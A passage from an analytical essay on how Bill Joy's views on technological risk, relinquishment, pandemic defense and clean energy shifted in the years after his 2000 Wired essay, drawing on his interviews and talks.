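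Joy feared that if technology let a few people do enormous harm, frightened governments would build a police state, so people might have to give up some of the technology's power to stay free. Kurzweil feared that a broad ban would also lead to a police state. If both are right, a free society would have to find limits it could enforce without mass surveillance.

Joy also took computer viruses more seriously than he had in the essay. The interview's headline, "Hope Is a Lousy Defense," comes from his remark that people were just lucky nobody had released a virus that erased disk drives. He had told Schlender that a teenager could shut down corporate America with a small change to the Sobig virus. The wave of AI-assisted hacking in 2026 is closer to this fear than to anything in the essay.

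### The biodefense fund

In 2005 Joy joined his friend John Doerr as a partner at Kleiner Perkins Caufield & Byers, a venture capital firm in Silicon Valley. That October, he and Kurzweil published their article about the 1918 influenza genome. It worried Doerr and others at the firm, who began looking at how well the world was prepared for a pandemic and found many gaps.

In February 2006 Kleiner Perkins announced a $200 million fund for biodefense and pandemic preparedness. Joy told the TED audience that this was a substantial sum for the firm, whose last general fund had been $400 million. He hoped to get roughly ten projects to market within a couple of years. Tamiflu was the only antiviral drug worth stockpiling against influenza, and some strains already resisted it. Joy wanted several drugs that doctors could combine, as they did against HIV. He also wanted faster tests, better monitoring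 of outbreaks, and vaccines that worked against many strains and took little time to make.

The list was a good one, as the gaps were still there when Covid-19 arrived fourteen years later. Many countries ran short of tests, and doctors had no antiviral drug known to work against the disease. But the fund was very small for the job, at less than 1 percent of what Kurzweil had wanted the government to spend on defenses in a single year.

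Joy had written in 2000 that shields would fail, and had told Walker that a defense has to be perfect. At TED he used a different standard, saying that the investment might not stop a pandemic but made one less likely to get past people's defenses. This is the most important change in his argument after 2000, because it weakens premise 5, on which his case for relinquishment depended.

But he didn't think defense was enough. He asked the TED audience whether technology for education, the environment and pandemics would solve the larger problem he had described in Wired, and answered, "I'm afraid the answer is really no." More technology would also give more power to anyone who wanted to misuse it. He told Huang that scientists who turn AIDS into a chronic disease or develop broad-spectrum cures could put the same tools in the hands of "people of bad intent."

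Joy even wondered whether a perfect defense would be a mistake. When an interviewer asked what question he would put to a god of technology, he suggested that a perfectly immune species couldn't evolve, because nothing would select among its members. If society likewise had to stay vulnerable to adapt, attackers would always have the advantage. The analogy is weak because a society can learn without people dying. Engineers can study a near miss, and a company can update a vaccine without waiting for natural selection to make people resistant.

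### A smaller disaster and an insurance plan

Joy told Huang that he didn't expect extinction this century. He had never given a probability of his own, so this isn't strictly a lower estimate, but it is a much milder claim than his essay about the survival of the species suggests. He now talked mostly about a pandemic, which he said could kill a thousand times as many people as a normal flu season. That figure is high but not absurd, given that the 1918 influenza killed nearly 3 percent of the people then alive. The same share of the 2006 population would have been about 180 million people, roughly 400 times the toll of an average season.

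His remedy had also changed. He still wanted to restrict access to some information, such as the gene sequences of pathogens, and told the TED audience that people who value free speech would find this hard to accept. But he now emphasized insurance at least as much, which had been one of five measures in his 2000 Libération article. A company with a new drug would have to convince an actuary, who calculates risks for insurers, that the drug was safe enough to cover, and would no longer need a regulator's approval.

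The premium would depend heavily on the actuary's guess. Suppose some research might cause a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. If the chance is one in a million each year, a fair premium is $10 million a year, which a large drug company could easily pay. If the chance is one in 10,000, the premium is $1 billion a year, and the research stops. Nobody has the data to choose between those two probabilities. Still, insurance suits a pandemic better than extinction, so it fitted Joy's milder claim.

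### The essay's origin, retold

At TED, Joy later gave a different account of how he came to write the essay. He said he had been studying which technologies could reduce global poverty, and had found that simple things like clean water saved more lives than antibiotics. When he turned to more powerful technologies, he said, he became concerned about how people could abuse them.

Bochannek (2011) interviewed Joy for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Bill Joy* and asked what had inspired the essay. Joy said that there had been a lot of utopian talk at the time, and that he had come up with "a story arc" while working on a poverty project at the Aspen Institute. He took it to the editor of Wired, who helped him write it because it "needed to be told in a certain way." Joy didn't mention the bar at Lake Tahoe, Kurzweil or Hasslacher in either account.

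The two versions are compatible, since Joy could have been shaken by Kurzweil in 1998 and then learned more about the new technologies through the poverty project. The essay is also better evidence of what happened in 1998 and 1999 than the account he gave more than a decade later. But according to the interview, an editor helped shape the story, which is a reason to be more careful about reading much into the bar scene's prominence in the essay, though not to doubt that the meeting took place.

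### Clean energy

Joy told Bochannek that the issues in the essay "still bear down on us," but that for him climate change had become almost more pressing. This nearly reversed what he had told Walker. He worried that warming would cause more warming, because melting tundra releases methane and shrinking ice caps reflect less sunlight. He also had a personal reason for the change. He could help find technical solutions, whereas he thought he wasn't very good at policy and found it depressing.

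The interview took place on March 30, 2011, when engineers in Japan had been struggling for almost three weeks to control the damaged reactors at Fukushima. Joy said that something able to replicate would be far harder to deal with, "almost beyond our imagination." He also said that some thousand-year event happens every few years. That is right if there are enough kinds of disaster. With 300 unrelated dangers, each expected once in a thousand years, one will happen about every three years. This is a good reason to keep reserves and emergency plans, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether an engineered plague is among the more likely dangers.

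Kleiner Perkins had by then invested in fifty or sixty companies working on sustainability, and Joy hoped this would be the best work of his life. In 2017 he was on the board of one such company, Ionic Materials, which had invented a solid plastic to replace the flammable liquid in batteries. He told Gardels, the editor of the WorldPost, that the plastic would make rechargeable alkaline batteries possible, with materials costing less than $10 per kilowatt-hour of storage, compared with up to $125 for the most advanced lithium-ion batteries. He expected the first batteries using the plastic to be in high-volume production within two to three years.

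Lithium-ion batteries still dominate both electric cars and grid storage. Joy had warned that people overestimate their design abilities, but he was probably too hopeful about this design himself. He didn't rely on invention alone, and told Gardels that cutting emissions fast enough would take "both the profit motive and government support," including programs to retire coal and gas plants early.

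That year Joy also talked to the journalist Steven Levy about the essay. Joy said that genetic technology had turned out to be the really dangerous nanotechnology. This is a sensible revision, since living cells are still the only tiny replicators that can find their own food. He also saw ethical risks and danger in AI, but he didn't know how to slow it down and preferred to invent useful things.

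### The record after 2017

The public record of Joy's views is thin after that. The latest item seems to be a talk to computer scientists at Berkeley, around 2025, on fifty years of computing. The organizers' notice, CSGE's *50 Years of Advancements*, describes a talk that would cover the future of scientific and AI computing and include "some thoughts on managing technology and addressing climate change." It lists the Wired essay among his achievements, between Sun and Kleiner Perkins, and describes him as an investor in the company Nodra.AI and its unpaid advisor.

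An unsigned summary of the talk, EdTech Türkiye's *Bill Joy's Vision*, describes him discussing AI's effects on jobs, privacy and inequality. It includes no quotations and is general enough to fit almost any lecture on the subject, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks. Joy has no detailed statement on record about the AI systems of 2026, and no recorded comment on the proposals to ban superintelligence, which resemble his own.

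### Whether his investments contradicted the essay

Reiss put a version of this charge to Joy in 2003. He told Joy that a cynic would say the essay made noise and resulted in Joy appearing in an Audi advertisement with "Jini" and "Java" painted on his face. Joy talked about the Bush administration instead of answering.

His investments are a fairer test. Batteries don't conflict with the essay, because they can't copy themselves or help anyone kill at a distance. His firm also set aside $100 million for green technology, including new materials. At TED he was enthusiastic about carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that are extremely strong and conduct electricity. They are a form of nanotechnology, but the essay's case against nanotechnology was about things that can reproduce, which nanotubes can't. Vaccines and antiviral drugs are less clear, because he said himself that the knowledge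 behind them can help an attacker.

Joy's investments in computer chips are the hardest to defend. He told the TED audience that he had invested in companies that would help extend Moore's law and make chips about a hundred times better. He imagined giving everyone in the world a computer that cost $100 or even $10. But he had written in the essay that the growth of computing power would make human-level machines possible by 2030, and he didn't say why it was now safe to speed up that growth. His stake in Nodra.AI raises the same question.

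Joy wrote in the essay that if he came to believe his work on software was making the world more dangerous, he would be morally obligated to stop, and that he could imagine such a day. He worked at Sun for three more years, and he told Schlender that he left because he didn't want to start another five-year project, not because the work was dangerous. This doesn't show that the essay was wrong, but he was asking other scientists to give up promising work, and they could reasonably have asked what he had given up himself.

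### Whether he recanted

Danaylov (2010), in *Bill Joy At TED*, thought Joy's TED talk showed that he had changed from a pessimist into "something of a cautiously optimistic agnostic." The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk* treated the talk as an update of the essay and highlighted Joy's statement that technology won't solve the problem. Danaylov was right that the tone was much more cheerful, but the statement the Foresight Institute highlighted matters more to Joy's argument.

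In 2003 Joy said that he stood by the whole essay, in 2006 that its central problem remained unsolved, and in 2011 that its issues still needed attention. But he narrowed his claim from a warning that any of three technologies might drive humanity extinct to a warning of a catastrophe that would most likely come from biology. He also changed his strategy to finding inventions to fund, because he was better at that than at giving warnings, which he disliked.

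The change is greatest for relinquishment. Joy never withdrew the proposal, and in 2006 he was still asking for limits on dangerous information. But he couldn't write the book that would have explained how to carry it out, and by 2017 he had no suggestion for how to apply it to AI.
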